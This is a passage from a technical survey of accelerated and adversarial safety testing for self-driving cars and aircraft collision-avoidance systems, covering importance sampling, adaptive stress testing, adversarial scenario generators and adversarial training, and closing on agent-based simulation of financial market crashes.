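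To find those moments, the engineers need a stand-in for the car under test, a simple driving model whose reactions they can compute in advance. For each nearby vehicle in a situation s, they consider every manoeuvre a that it might make. They multiply φ(a|s), the probability that a human driver would make it, by Q(s,a), the probability that the stand-in would then crash. The sum over all manoeuvres is the criticality of the situation,

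V(s) = Σ φ(a|s) Q(s,a).

The vehicle keeps driving like a person when the criticality is zero. When it is positive, the engineers sample dangerous manoeuvres more often, ideally in proportion to φ(a|s) Q(s,a).

Suppose a driver in the next lane cuts in sharply once in 1,000 such moments, the stand-in then crashes half the time, and every other manoeuvre is harmless. The criticality is 0.0005. If the engineers make the driver cut in half the time, a run with the cut-in has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and a run without it has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2. All other vehicles contribute a factor of 1, as does this one at every other moment, so the weight of a long drive with three critical moments is the product of three factors instead of many thousands.

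### Training only on critical moments

The 2021 method used hand-written rules to decide how often the chosen vehicle should misbehave. In *Nature* in 2023, Feng and colleagues used a neural network to make this decision. They built a driver model from recordings of human drivers in two large University of Michigan programmes. The model gives the probability of each manoeuvre at every step. Every tenth of a second, a vehicle in their motorway simulations has 33 options: a lane change to either side, or one of 31 accelerations from hard braking to brisk speeding up. They couldn't use the standard drivers in SUMO, the open-source traffic simulator they used, because its designers had made those drivers incapable of crashing.

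The criticality measure still picks the moment, the vehicle and the dangerous manoeuvre. The network receives the positions and speeds of the traffic and returns one number, the probability that the vehicle will go through with it. Feng and colleagues train the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and adjusts itself to earn a higher reward. The reward for a run x is

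r(x) = −I(x) · W(x) · W_b(x).

I(x) is 1 if the car crashes and 0 otherwise, W(x) is the run's likelihood ratio under the network's current settings, and W_b(x) is its likelihood ratio under the rule that generated the training run. The average reward is the negative of the sum of squared weights that determines the estimate's variance, so a network with a higher average reward estimates the crash rate more precisely from the same number of runs.

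Ordinary reinforcement learning fails here because crashes are rare. During most of a drive, nothing the other vehicles do affects the chance of a crash. The learning program still treats their actions in those moments as contributing to the outcome, and the resulting noise obscures the few informative moments. *Dense* reinforcement learning deletes the uninformative moments and joins the rest together. Feng and colleagues proved that this leaves the average direction of learning unchanged and never increases its variance. With a further assumption, which they consider valid early in training, the variance falls at least in proportion to the moments deleted.

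They compared the two approaches on a simpler task, in which a network controlled the eight nearest vehicles and was trained only to make the car crash. The dense version discarded 99.3 per cent of the time steps and learned to cause crashes, in one case by boxing the car in with three vehicles. The ordinary version, which used all the data, made no progress.

The training runs for the crash-rate task came from a fixed rule, under which the chosen vehicle made its dangerous manoeuvre 1 per cent of the time. When Feng and colleagues instead let the network generate its own runs, the raw crash rate rose during training, which looked like success, but the weighted estimate came out too low. Only crashes earn a negative reward, so a network that stops producing the crashes it handles badly looks better on its own data.

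### Checking the accelerated rate

Feng and colleagues also ran the simulation without acceleration to check whether the weights gave the right answer. They simulated 234 million ordinary runs on 400 metres of two-lane motorway, and about one in 6.3 million ended in a crash. Of 3.15 million accelerated runs, about one in 310 ended in a crash. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the test. The rates for each type of crash, the speed differences at impact and the gaps in near misses also agreed.

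That precision was modest because, at such a low rate, 234 million runs contain only about 37 crashes. This gives the overall rate to within about 27 per cent at 90 per cent confidence, so the check would have revealed an estimate that was wrong by a factor of two, but probably not one that was wrong by a fifth. The check was less precise for individual types of crash.

Feng and colleagues report that plain simulation needs 1,000 to 100,000 times as many tests as their method to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent.

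| Test | Tests without acceleration | Tests with acceleration | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, motorway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

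The real car was a Lincoln MKZ hybrid running Autoware, an open-source driving system. It drove on a four-kilometre motorway loop at the American Center for Mobility in Ypsilanti, Michigan, and on the streets of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track in Ann Arbor. The roads were empty. A computer simulated the surrounding traffic and sent each virtual vehicle's position to the car by radio, and the virtual vehicles reacted to the real car's position. This put no one's life at risk, but the car did not have to detect other vehicles, so perception errors could hardly contribute to the crash rate.

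The largest speed-ups come from these two tracks, but they are the least well supported. The full driver model would still have required around 10,000 laps, too many for a university, so the group switched to simplified drivers for the track tests. Nobody can drive a real car round a track 25 million times, so the crash rates from the tracks can't be checked against an unaccelerated rate. The factor of about 2,000 from the simulations is better supported. The university's announcement, Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), put the saving at 99.99 per cent of test miles, which would be a factor of 10,000.

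Feng and colleagues wrote in 2023 that driverless cars were still significantly less safe than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that by July 2026, Waymo's driverless cars in four American cities had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Deployment now provides direct evidence about crashes this common. Accelerated testing is more useful for software that has not yet been on the road and for crashes too rare to count.

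### When the car differs from its stand-in

The network that Feng and colleagues trained also worked on a second simulated car without retraining, and testing was again about 1,000 times faster than with plain simulation. Such transfer is not guaranteed, as Yang and colleagues found with their overcautious stand-in. They instead used three stand-ins, with normal, aggressive and conservative styles. An equal mixture of the three is safe but inefficient, because many runs simulate situations that would cause problems for a stand-in but not for the car.

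Their adaptive test environment adjusts the mixture to the car. The engineers start the car in many critical situations and record how often it crashes after each manoeuvre by the vehicles around it. They concentrate on situations where the car's results differ most from the mixture's predictions, then choose the shares of the three stand-ins that bring the predictions closest to the results. One test car was secretly a copy of the normal stand-in, and the method gave that stand-in a share of 95 per cent. Another was trained by reinforcement learning and resembled none of the three. For that car, the method gave shares of 65 per cent to the normal stand-in, 33 per cent to the conservative one and 2 per cent to the aggressive one.

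Finding the shares took between 35,000 and 49,000 runs. The adjusted mixture then needed 22 to 38 per cent fewer tests than the equal one, or between 1.5 and 3.7 million, depending on the car. This was about 45 times faster than plain simulation. That speed-up is much smaller than the earlier factor of 2,000, though the two aren't directly comparable because this study's overtaking manoeuvres differ from the earlier motorway tests. An engineer who knows less about the car needs more runs to guard against missing its crashes.

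### Encounters with another company's car

All these methods adapt the test to the car under test. The vehicles around it are still models of human drivers, and the crash rate that comes out is the rate among human drivers. If a share s of the vehicles that the car meets are automated, its overall crash rate per encounter is

p = (1 − s) p_human + s p_automated,

and accelerated testing estimates only p_human. Suppose that encounters with automated vehicles are ten times as dangerous. When one vehicle in twenty is automated, the true rate is 45 per cent above the estimate. When half of them are, it is five and a half times the estimate. Such encounters could also be safer than those with people, in which case the estimate is too high. A simulation with only human drivers can't distinguish the two cases.

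The human driver model may be wrong even for people, because it is based on recordings of human drivers mostly among other human drivers, and people may treat a driverless car differently. Alam, Zhang and colleagues analysed 970 collision reports that companies had filed in California up to March 2026. The largest group, 27.4 per cent, were rear-end crashes in which the automated vehicle had stopped. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, found that most current methods either model every vehicle as human-like or ignore how people adapt to automated ones. It also found that no large datasets yet track how people and automated vehicles interact as the automated share grows. Without such data, engineers have little basis for a nominal distribution of mixed traffic.

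*Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) refers to reports of real deadlocks in which several cars from a single company blocked one another at narrow junctions without traffic lights and in parking lots. Its example is two vehicles that meet in a narrow corridor with one waiting bay. Either vehicle can pull into the bay while the other passes, and both solutions are equally good. But each vehicle has to choose without knowing the other's choice, and if both pull in or both press on, they are stuck. Using the same software does not by itself solve the problem, because two identical programs in mirror-image positions may keep making the same choice.

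*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. In each of 40 simulations, both had to make way for an emergency vehicle coming up behind them on a two-lane road. The American model pulled over to the right and the Indian model to the left, and they failed to coordinate in 31 cases (77.5 per cent), although each followed its own rules correctly. But these were language models deliberately trained on conflicting rules, whereas two companies in the same city would teach their cars the same traffic law. The experiment shows how such a failure can arise, but not how often it would on real roads.

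Ghiro, Franceschini and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous CACC Coexistence*, came closer to a realistic mixed fleet. They simulated platoons, which are lines of cars that follow one another closely and coordinate by radio. Each platoon mixed three published control programs, as if the cars came from different manufacturers. Two of the programs, Ploeg and PATH, respond only to vehicles ahead, while the third, GSBL, also responds to the car behind. They tested every combination for platoons of four and eight cars. Sixteen cars allow more than 14 million combinations, so they tested 1,000 chosen at random. The lead car either varied its speed between 90 and 110 kilometres per hour or braked from 100 kilometres per hour to a standstill at 8 metres per second squared.

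A car's loss was how much smaller its smallest gap to the car in front was than the gap it would have kept in a platoon where every car ran the same program as it did. During emergency braking, the worst loss was 1.78 metres with four cars, 2.80 metres with eight and 3.65 metres with sixteen. No car came close to a collision. The worst results consistently involved GSBL, and without it the worst loss in an eight-car platoon was only 0.75 metres. The sixteen-car tests covered a random 1,000 of 14 million combinations, so they may well have missed the worst one.

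The result is reassuring about those three programs, but the researchers had to modify the system before they could mix them. GSBL's emergency mode assumes that all the other cars run GSBL too, so the researchers wrote a new rule to trigger it. They also gave every car a rule for choosing which vehicle ahead to treat as its leader. Competing manufacturers would have to agree on such changes before their cars met. Radio contact was always reliable in these tests. Ghiro and colleagues also simulated streams of traffic on a ring road. Across both sets of experiments, they found that some combinations are robust and safe while others have critical limitations in safety, comfort or efficiency.

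This problem was easier to handle in aviation because all TCAS units run versions of one published standard. Espindle and colleagues could therefore put version 7.0 in one aircraft and version 7.1 in the other. The risk ratio for the mixed pair was 1.60 per cent, between the ratios for two 7.0 units and two 7.1 units. A carmaker can't run the same test with a competitor's driving software unless the competitor supplies it.

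Even with that software, engineers would have to change the method. Dense reinforcement learning makes background drivers do unlikely things more often, which is possible because the model of human driving gives each manoeuvre some probability. A driving program that always reacts in the same way to the same inputs gives one manoeuvre a probability of 1 and all others 0. If engineers force it to cut in where it never would, the run has a weight of zero in the estimate. They would instead have to oversample the conditions around the two programs, such as starting positions, sensor errors and the behaviour of nearby people, and they would need realistic frequencies for those conditions.

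Researchers have made more progress in finding bad encounters between automated vehicles than in estimating how often they occur. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) introduces EVITA, a tool that generates scenarios in which several automated vehicles must interact. Its developers evaluated it with more than one driving system, in several simulators and on varied roads. They call this approach interaction testing, and it aims to expose behaviour that emerges only when the vehicles meet.

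## Searching for failures with adversarial scenarios

A search tool such as EVITA produces a particular encounter that ends in a crash, which engineers can replay and study, rather than a crash rate. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this task, called falsification, from finding the most likely failure and from estimating the total probability of failure. Since falsification doesn't require an unbiased rate, engineers can steer the simulation toward a crash in any way that works and stop at the first one.

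### Rewarding a likely failure

Almost any car will crash if the driver next to it tries hard enough to cause a collision, so most of the crashes that a search could find are of little interest. *Adaptive stress testing* therefore looks for the most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat the search as a decision problem for an adversary, a program that controls the uncertain parts of the simulation. At each time step t, the adversary sees the state of the simulation, s_t, and chooses a disturbance, x_t, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a van driver's decision to accelerate. The system under test then reacts. The adversary tries to maximise

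p(x₀|s₀) × p(x₁|s₁) × p(x₂|s₂) × …,

which is the probability of the whole sequence under the nominal distribution, on condition that the run ends in a failure.

The adversary learns by reinforcement learning, which requires a reward at each step:

- R_E, a fixed bonus, at the end of a run that fails
- −d at the end of a run that doesn't fail, where d is the distance by which it missed a failure
- log p(x_t|s_t) at every earlier step.

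Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the adversary loses more reward the less likely its disturbances are. If a van at the junction fails to give way (one chance in 1,000) while low sun blinds the car's camera (one in 100), the logarithms add up to about −11.5. If the crash instead requires the van to ignore the right of way and also accelerate violently (one in 10,000), they add up to about −16.1, so the crash with low sun gives the adversary more reward. The bonus has to be large because, without it, an uneventful run in which the van misses by three metres would score about −3, higher than either crash.

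Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that no other failure is more likely than the most likely one. This limits the probability of each failure but not their sum. Ten thousand other failures, each a tenth as likely as the top one, are together a thousand times as likely. Koren and colleagues also warn that the search can settle on a local optimum, in which case a more likely failure may exist elsewhere.

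### Near collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, the successor to the collision-avoidance system TCAS. The American standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018. The US Federal Aviation Administration had supplied the prototypes as compiled programs, so the adversary could not inspect their internal state. Instead of choosing disturbances directly, the adversary chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds reproduce the same encounter, so the adversary can return to a promising moment and try a different continuation. Using Monte Carlo tree search, it spends most of its runs on seed sequences that have earned high rewards, but still tries some neglected ones.

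The two-aircraft encounters started from situations drawn from MIT Lincoln Laboratory's encounter model. Pilots obeyed every advisory, the first after five seconds and later ones after three, and the adversary controlled any flying the advisories did not dictate. Searches of 2,000 runs each found a near mid-air collision from 18 of 100 starting situations. The risk to an ordinary flight is far lower than 18 per cent, because the search deliberately looked for collisions. Plain simulation with the same computing time found no near collisions.

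In several cases, the two aircraft passed through each other's altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded. The pilot, now below the other aircraft, then followed an instruction to climb. Most near collisions had more than one cause, such as a badly timed crossing combined with the aircraft turning towards each other.

With three aircraft, the adversary found near collisions from 25 of 100 starting situations, and some of these involved a failure that no test of two aircraft could reveal. The units coordinate in pairs to settle which aircraft goes up and which goes down. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from the other two normally stays level while they pass above and below it. In the failures, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and got the same advisory, and none gained any vertical separation. The search had independently found a flaw that the ACAS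 X developers already knew about. It couldn't show how common the flaw was, because these encounters started from an artificial arrangement, with the aircraft evenly spaced on a circle and all heading for the centre.

Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side on the same seeds and rewarded the adversary when one system failed and the other didn't. From 2,700 starting situations, it found 10 in which only ACAS X failed. With the roles reversed, it found 22 in which only TCAS failed. These counts don't measure relative risk, since a freak encounter counts as much as a plausible one. Ordinary simulations on three large sets of encounters provide better evidence. In those, ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by 17 to 54 per cent relative to TCAS. The side-by-side search was more useful for explaining why ACAS X sometimes fails where TCAS doesn't. ACAS X waits longer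 before it alerts the pilots, which avoids many unnecessary alarms but sometimes leaves too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

### Crashes that teach nothing

If the adversary is rewarded for crashes and isn't penalised for unlikely behaviour, it learns to ram the car under test. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (Hao, Cui and colleagues, 2023) shows typical examples, in which vehicles drive head-on into the car, back into its rear, or hit its side at a right angle. Engineers can't use such a crash to improve the car's response if no response would have prevented it.

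A bad adversary can therefore produce a high collision rate. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) tests several attackers against the same trained driver. The driver crashed in 17 per cent of runs in unaltered recorded traffic and in 41 per cent against the paper's own attacker, ADV-0, which has to stay close to ordinary driving. It crashed in 70 per cent of runs against a simple heuristic attacker.

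Hao and colleagues trained a model of human driving on two sets of traffic recordings and based the adversary's reward partly on how closely its behaviour matched the model. The logarithm in adaptive stress testing has a similar effect. In both cases, the adversary can still behave implausibly to cause a crash if the bonus for crashing is large enough. Methods from 2026 tend to set firmer limits on implausible behaviour.

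### Limits on the adversary

*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) restricts the attacking vehicle to likely human behaviour. At each step, a network trained on recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset ranks 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate by probability, and the attacker may use only the top 20. It takes the option that brings it closest to the car under test, unless a second network predicts that even an ideal driver could not then avoid a collision.

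The attacker caused collisions in 20 per cent of scenarios when permitted 10 options and in 76 per cent when permitted 20. Allowing 100 options raised the rate only to 81 per cent and made the attacker's speeds much less realistic. Their Jensen–Shannon divergence from the recorded speeds, which is zero for identical distributions, rose from 0.16 to 0.52.

The limit applies to each step separately, so an attacker that takes its twentieth most likely option every time may still drive very oddly over the whole run. The limit also comes from recordings of people, so the attacker never imitates moves that only another company's driverless car would make.

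Cui and colleagues count collisions while the car under test replays its recorded path and so cannot brake. They then give control to a planner that can react, and measure how often it avoids the collision. On the Waymo scenarios, it did so in 86.5 per cent of cases. The figure fell to 52.7 per cent without the avoidability check, and to 32.4 per cent against a rival generator called ADV-BMT. Cui and colleagues conclude that most of ADV-BMT's collisions were unavoidable, but the evidence doesn't establish this, because a planner can crash where a better one would not. The same planner also drove the car in part of the data used to train the avoidability network. Engineers looking for faults in this planner would be most interested in the 13.5 per cent of cases in which it failed.

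Other methods limit the attacker by physics. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot*, calculate the shortest distance in which two vehicles could stop if both reacted instantly and braked as hard as possible. For vehicles approaching head-on at speeds v₁ and v₂, with maximum decelerations a₁ and a₂, this is

v₁²/(2a₁) + v₂²/(2a₂).

Two cars driving towards each other at 15 metres per second, each able to brake at 8 metres per second squared, need about 28 metres between them to stop. If the attacker turns into the car's path 20 metres ahead, braking can't prevent the crash. ScenePilot also calculates how far the car could swerve in the time available. It combines the results into a feasibility score, which is negative when neither braking nor steering would avoid the crash.

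An adversary with only this limit tends to make extreme manoeuvres at the edge of what physics allows. ScenePilot therefore also trains a network to predict how likely the tested driver is to crash. The adversary maximises this predicted risk while keeping the feasibility score above a threshold. Whenever the adversary is about to make a crash unavoidable, its training switches to restoring feasibility. This is meant to find crashes that a better driver would have avoided. In a red-light scenario, the physical limit alone produced crashes in 75 per cent of runs, and the full method in 93 per cent. The full method's crashes were also more varied, and covered about two and a half times as much of the region between what the driver can handle and what physics allows.

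ScenePilot made three trained drivers crash in 89.3 per cent of runs across eight types of traffic conflict in the simulator CARLA. These drivers were very weak, since each received only four numbers as input, and just one concerned other traffic: whether there was a vehicle in front. Ruan and colleagues also tried 100 left-turn scenarios on more capable systems. CARLA's own autopilot crashed in 11 per cent, and two learned planners with much richer input crashed in 15 and 16 per cent. An older generator, KING, produced crash rates of 9, 0 and 4 per cent on the same three systems.

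### Turning ordinary traffic into dangerous traffic

An adversary isn't the only source of dangerous scenarios. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation*, learn from real dangerous scenes, which they argue is more realistic because real drivers rarely try to hit anyone. They first train a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses a traffic scene into a short list of numbers, called its latent description, and expands such a list into movements for every vehicle. Scenes with hard braking or sharp cut-ins occupy their own regions of this latent space. Another network learns how to get there from an ordinary scene. In training, it receives points on the straight line

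Z_t = (1 − t) Z₀ + t Z₁

between an ordinary description Z₀ and a dangerous one Z₁, and learns to predict the displacement Z₁ − Z₀. To create a dangerous scene, the engineers start from an ordinary one, follow the predicted direction in small steps and expand the result. If they stop halfway, they get a milder scene.

Because Gong and colleagues found only about 500 dangerous clips in their driving logs, they added about 10,000 simulated ones in which a vehicle cuts in or brakes hard. When 40 or 60 per cent of the second network's examples were real, 58 per cent of the generated scenes contained a near miss, defined as a moment when a collision was less than three seconds away. The share was 40 per cent with only simulated examples and 35 per cent with only real ones.

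| Method | Test data | Result | Main comparison | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaFeR | 1,000 Waymo scenarios | 76.1% collisions with a replayed car | ADV-BMT, 91.5% | Speed divergence 0.161, against 0.251 |
| SaFeR | 1,000 nuPlan scenarios | 75.7% collisions with a replayed car | ADV-BMT, 87.7% | Speed divergence 0.179, against 0.287 |
| ScenePilot | Eight conflict types in CARLA | 89.3% crashes by three simple drivers | ChatScene, 83.1% | Fewer physically unavoidable moments before the crash |
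| Conditional Flow-VAE | About 100 real dangerous clips | 45.8% near misses | STRIVE, 30.2% | Speed divergence 0.262, against 0.277 |

The results in the table can't be ranked against one another because the test setups differ. A replayed car can't brake, and ScenePilot's drivers could hardly see. Conditional Flow-VAE moves every vehicle itself, so its near misses involve no system under test. In its scenarios, 1.6 per cent of vehicles collided, compared with 7 per cent for STRIVE, which searches the latent space for collisions. With about 100 test clips, each near-miss percentage has a standard error of about five points.

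The same generator can serve both purposes. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation*, use a diffusion model, which turns random noise into vehicle movements step by step. They steer each step towards either avoiding a collision or causing one.

### What a discovered failure proves

One valid failure refutes a claim that something never happens. If a developer says its car will never hit a van that a competent driver could have avoided, a single replayable crash disproves this, provided that the simulator's physics are accurate and the crash was avoidable.

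Claims about rates are harder to refute. The simulator's crash rate is at least the probability of any one crash under the nominal distribution, so finding a crash with a probability above one in a million would disprove a claim of one crash in a million. But speeds, angles and timings vary continuously, and any exact combination of them has a probability of zero, so the simulator reports a probability density instead. One of the near collisions with ACAS X had a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Lee and colleagues use this figure as a relative measure of likelihood, rather than as the chance that the encounter will occur.

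*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a critique of current practice, objects that developers often count failures without accounting for near-duplicates or for how common the situations are on real roads. A search can inflate such a count by finding the same crash 300 times.

A search that finds nothing proves even less. When the adversary failed in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether those encounters were safe or whether the search had missed a near collision. A failed search is stronger evidence if engineers can show how much of the space it explored. *WM-Cov* (2026) measures this by dividing each feature of an encounter, such as the type of interaction or the level of risk, into bins. The coverage of feature d, Cov_d, is the share of its permitted bins that the tests reach. Since failures often depend on combinations, the measure also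 includes the share of pairs of bins that occur together:

Cov = α Σ w_d Cov_d + (1 − α) Cov_pair.

The weights w_d add up to 1, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between single bins and pairs.

Suppose an engineer distinguishes five van speeds, four manoeuvres and three levels of visibility. Five well-chosen runs can reach all 12 single bins and 15 of the 47 pairs. With equal weights and α = 0.5, coverage is 66 per cent, although the runs include only five of the 60 full combinations. A set of runs can therefore score high on this scale and still leave most combinations untested.

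Even a crude coverage measure can expose a serious omission. The engineers in the earlier example who sampled only very fast vans would have seen at once that the bin for very slow vans was empty. But coverage can't reveal a feature that nobody listed, such as a map error shared by both vehicles, and a bin counts as covered after one safe run even if the car would crash under other conditions in the same bin. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites earlier work that found no systematic way to determine meaningful coverage when engineers select test parameters.

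### Whether different searches find the same failures

Two search methods can find similar numbers of collisions but different types. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) compared its method with the older AV-Fuzzer on a straight road. The two methods needed 12 and 13 steps on average to find the first collision, and they found similar totals, about 310 for the new method. AV-Fuzzer developed its scenarios in families, and all the collisions in a family were of the same type. It scored scenarios by how close the vehicles came, so the search kept returning to the same near miss. The new method also varied the kind of conflict between the vehicles, and a single parent scenario could lead to several types of collision.

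The number of distinct patterns is usually much smaller than the number of crashes. *Dynasto* (2026) reduced roughly 200 unique failures to about 12 patterns for each system it tested. It found up to 70 per cent more groups of similar failures than the methods it was compared with. No method is best in every scenario. *SimFusion* (2026) found the most varied failures when another vehicle cut in front of the driving system Autoware, but a different search found more variety in an emergency-braking scenario with the same system.

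The failures found also depend on the driver being tested, so a list of failures from one driver is a poor checklist for another. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) tested three drivers against the same adversary. A rule-based driver that kept rigidly to its lane was mainly vulnerable to collisions from the side, while a simple car-following model failed in many different ways. A partly learned driver crashed less often than the others, but its crashes were more severe.

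The overlap between searches can roughly indicate how many patterns remain undiscovered. If two independent searches each find 12 patterns, three of them in common, a method that ecologists use to count wild animals gives an estimate of 12 × 12 / 3 = 48 total patterns. But if both searches are guided by the distance between vehicles, they are not independent and will tend to find the same patterns, which makes the estimate too low.

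### Training on the crises a search finds

Developers can also use the discovered scenarios to train the driver. ADV-0 makes this a game in which the attacker gains what the driver loses. The driver's return, J, rewards progress and penalises crashes and leaving the road. Ideally, the attacker would choose each movement Y with a probability proportional to

P(Y) · exp(−J(Y)/τ),

where P(Y) is the movement's probability in ordinary traffic. The temperature, τ, controls how aggressive the attacker is. Near zero, it always picks the worst option for the driver, while at high values it hardly cares how the driver fares. An intermediate value of 0.1 produced the best drivers, probably because a more aggressive attacker overwhelms the driver early in training. As the driver improves, the attacker keeps learning which movements still cause it trouble.

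A driver might learn to beat one attacker but still fail against others. To check this, *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* tested every trained driver against every attacker, including two earlier methods, CAT and SAGE. The crash rates are averages over six learning algorithms, each with five training runs.

| Training | Ordinary recorded traffic | ADV-0 attacker | CAT attacker | SAGE attacker | Heuristic attacker |
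|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9% | 37.4% | 36.8% | 33.9% | 31.0% |
| Heuristic attacker | 20.1% | 33.1% | 31.1% | 31.2% | 27.9% |
| CAT attacker | 18.3% | 33.2% | 31.3% | 30.7% | 26.1% |
| ADV-0 attacker | 15.9% | 28.9% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 21.7% |

Training against ADV-0 reduced crashes by 23 per cent against ADV-0 and by 22 to 30 per cent against three attackers the drivers had not faced in training. The gains therefore carried over to new attackers, at least within one simulator and one source of traffic data. The trained drivers still crashed in about one in six ordinary runs, though some of those crashes may have happened because the recorded vehicles don't react to them. The experiment doesn't show whether an already good driver would improve as much.

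The training did not make the drivers overly cautious either. Those trained against ADV-0 completed 74 per cent of their ordinary routes, compared with 69 per cent for those trained only on recorded traffic. The choice of attacker seems to matter, though. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), drivers trained with SAGE completed 77 per cent of ordinary routes, compared with 67 per cent for those trained with CAT. The SAGE drivers were also 29 per cent faster on average, with no clear difference in collisions.

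Matching the difficulty of the scenarios to the driver's ability also helps. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) predicts the driver's current chance of success in each scenario and uses the prediction to choose what to train on next. This reduced the crash rate by 26 per cent compared with an existing form of adversarial training, and reached the same standard in 59 per cent as many training steps.

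ScenePilot reports a much larger gain. Ruan and colleagues started with a driver that crashed in 85.4 per cent of dangerous test scenes. After further training on ScenePilot's scenarios, it crashed in 7.2 per cent. The test used new routes and scenes from several generators. But they trained and tested a separate copy of the driver on each of the eight types of conflict, so the 7.2 per cent is an average over eight specialised drivers. Training on ChatScene's scenarios reduced the average to 13.4 per cent, but it worked better for avoiding obstacles. On straight roads with an obstacle, the driver trained with ChatScene crashed in 5 per cent of scenes, against 20 per cent for the one trained with ScenePilot.

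These tests all use computer-generated crises, but *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* also tested its drivers on dangerous situations from real Waymo recordings, with simulated traffic that reacted to them. Drivers trained against ADV-0 had near misses in 63 per cent of these situations, compared with 83 per cent for CAT and 90 per cent for drivers trained only on recorded traffic.

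The paper also proves a lower bound on how well a driver will do in real traffic, assuming that real traffic stays within a set distance of the model of ordinary traffic. The bound is the driver's return against the attacker minus

(√2 γ V_max / (1 − γ)) · √D.

Here V_max is the highest possible return, γ is the weight of each time step relative to the one before, and D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the attacker's behaviour and ordinary traffic. With γ at 0.99, a common choice, the subtracted term is about 140 V_max √D. Unless D is below about 0.00005, this term exceeds V_max and the bound guarantees nothing. An attacker with so small a D would hardly differ from ordinary traffic, so the evidence that the training carries over to real roads comes from the Waymo recordings rather than the proof.

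## Simulating market stress with trading agents

Two traders who never deal with each other can still affect each other, because each one's sales lower the price the other sees. Through prices, a crisis can reach thousands of traders within minutes. Economists study this with *agent-based models*, simulations in which collective outcomes arise from the decisions of many separately programmed agents. Central banks have used them for years. *Agent based modeling at central banks*, a survey by economists at several European central banks, covers monetary policy, bank regulation and household finances.

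### How a simulated market works

Most exchanges match buyers and sellers through an *order book*, a list of offers that nobody has yet accepted. A limit order, such as one to buy 100 contracts at 99, names a price. A market order accepts the best offers waiting in the book. Suppose buyers are waiting for 100 contracts at 99, 100 at 98 and 100 at 97, and the cheapest seller asks 101. The mid-price, halfway between the highest bid and the lowest asking price, is 100. A market order to sell 250 contracts uses up the bids at 99 and 98 and half of those at 97, so the mid-price falls to 99. This fall is the order's *price impact*. If buyers had been waiting for 1,000 contracts at 99, the mid-price would not have moved.

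The modeller then fills the market with traders and gives each a rule. Typically some buy when the price is below what they think the asset is worth, some buy whatever has been rising, and some trade at random. Market makers offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the difference between the two prices. At every step, the computer shows each trader the market, collects the new orders, matches them and publishes the new price. Each trader's orders therefore change the price that the others respond to.

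To create stress, the modeller adds a shock, such as bad news or one very large sale. Whether a crisis follows depends mostly on the further sales that the fall in prices sets off. Some traders imitate others, as when trend followers sell because others have been selling. Others are forced to sell. A fund that bought with borrowed money may have to sell when losses reduce its collateral, and a fund with an automatic risk limit sells when it reaches that limit. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, recalls that in October 1987, formulas that sold into a falling market governed between 60 and 90 billion dollars of American shares. The Bank of England reported in November 2026 that hedge funds had probably contributed to the rise in French government bond yields by cutting positions bought with borrowed money.

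Suppose that every fall of 1 per cent sets off sales that lower the price by another m per cent. An initial shock of s per cent then grows to

s + ms + m²s + … = s / (1 − m).

A shock of 2 per cent ends as a fall of 4 per cent if m is 0.5, and 20 per cent if m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the fall stops only when something else intervenes, such as bargain hunters or a trading halt. A small error in m therefore changes the result far more in a fragile market than in a calm one.

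### Rebuilding the flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010 the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of American shares, lost more than 5 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as fast. Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues (2024) simulated that day in *High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis*, using a full order book and 140 traders. Each step represents a tenth of a second, so a nine-hour trading day takes 324,000 steps.

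| Trader | Number | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | 30 | Buys below the asset's supposed value and sells above it, at most once every ten seconds |
| Long-term momentum | 30 | Follows the price trend over roughly an hour |
| Short-term momentum | 30 | Follows the last few price changes |
| Noise | 30 | Buys or sells at random |
| Market maker | 20 | Quotes both prices until its holdings reach a limit, then sells them off and withdraws for 20 minutes |

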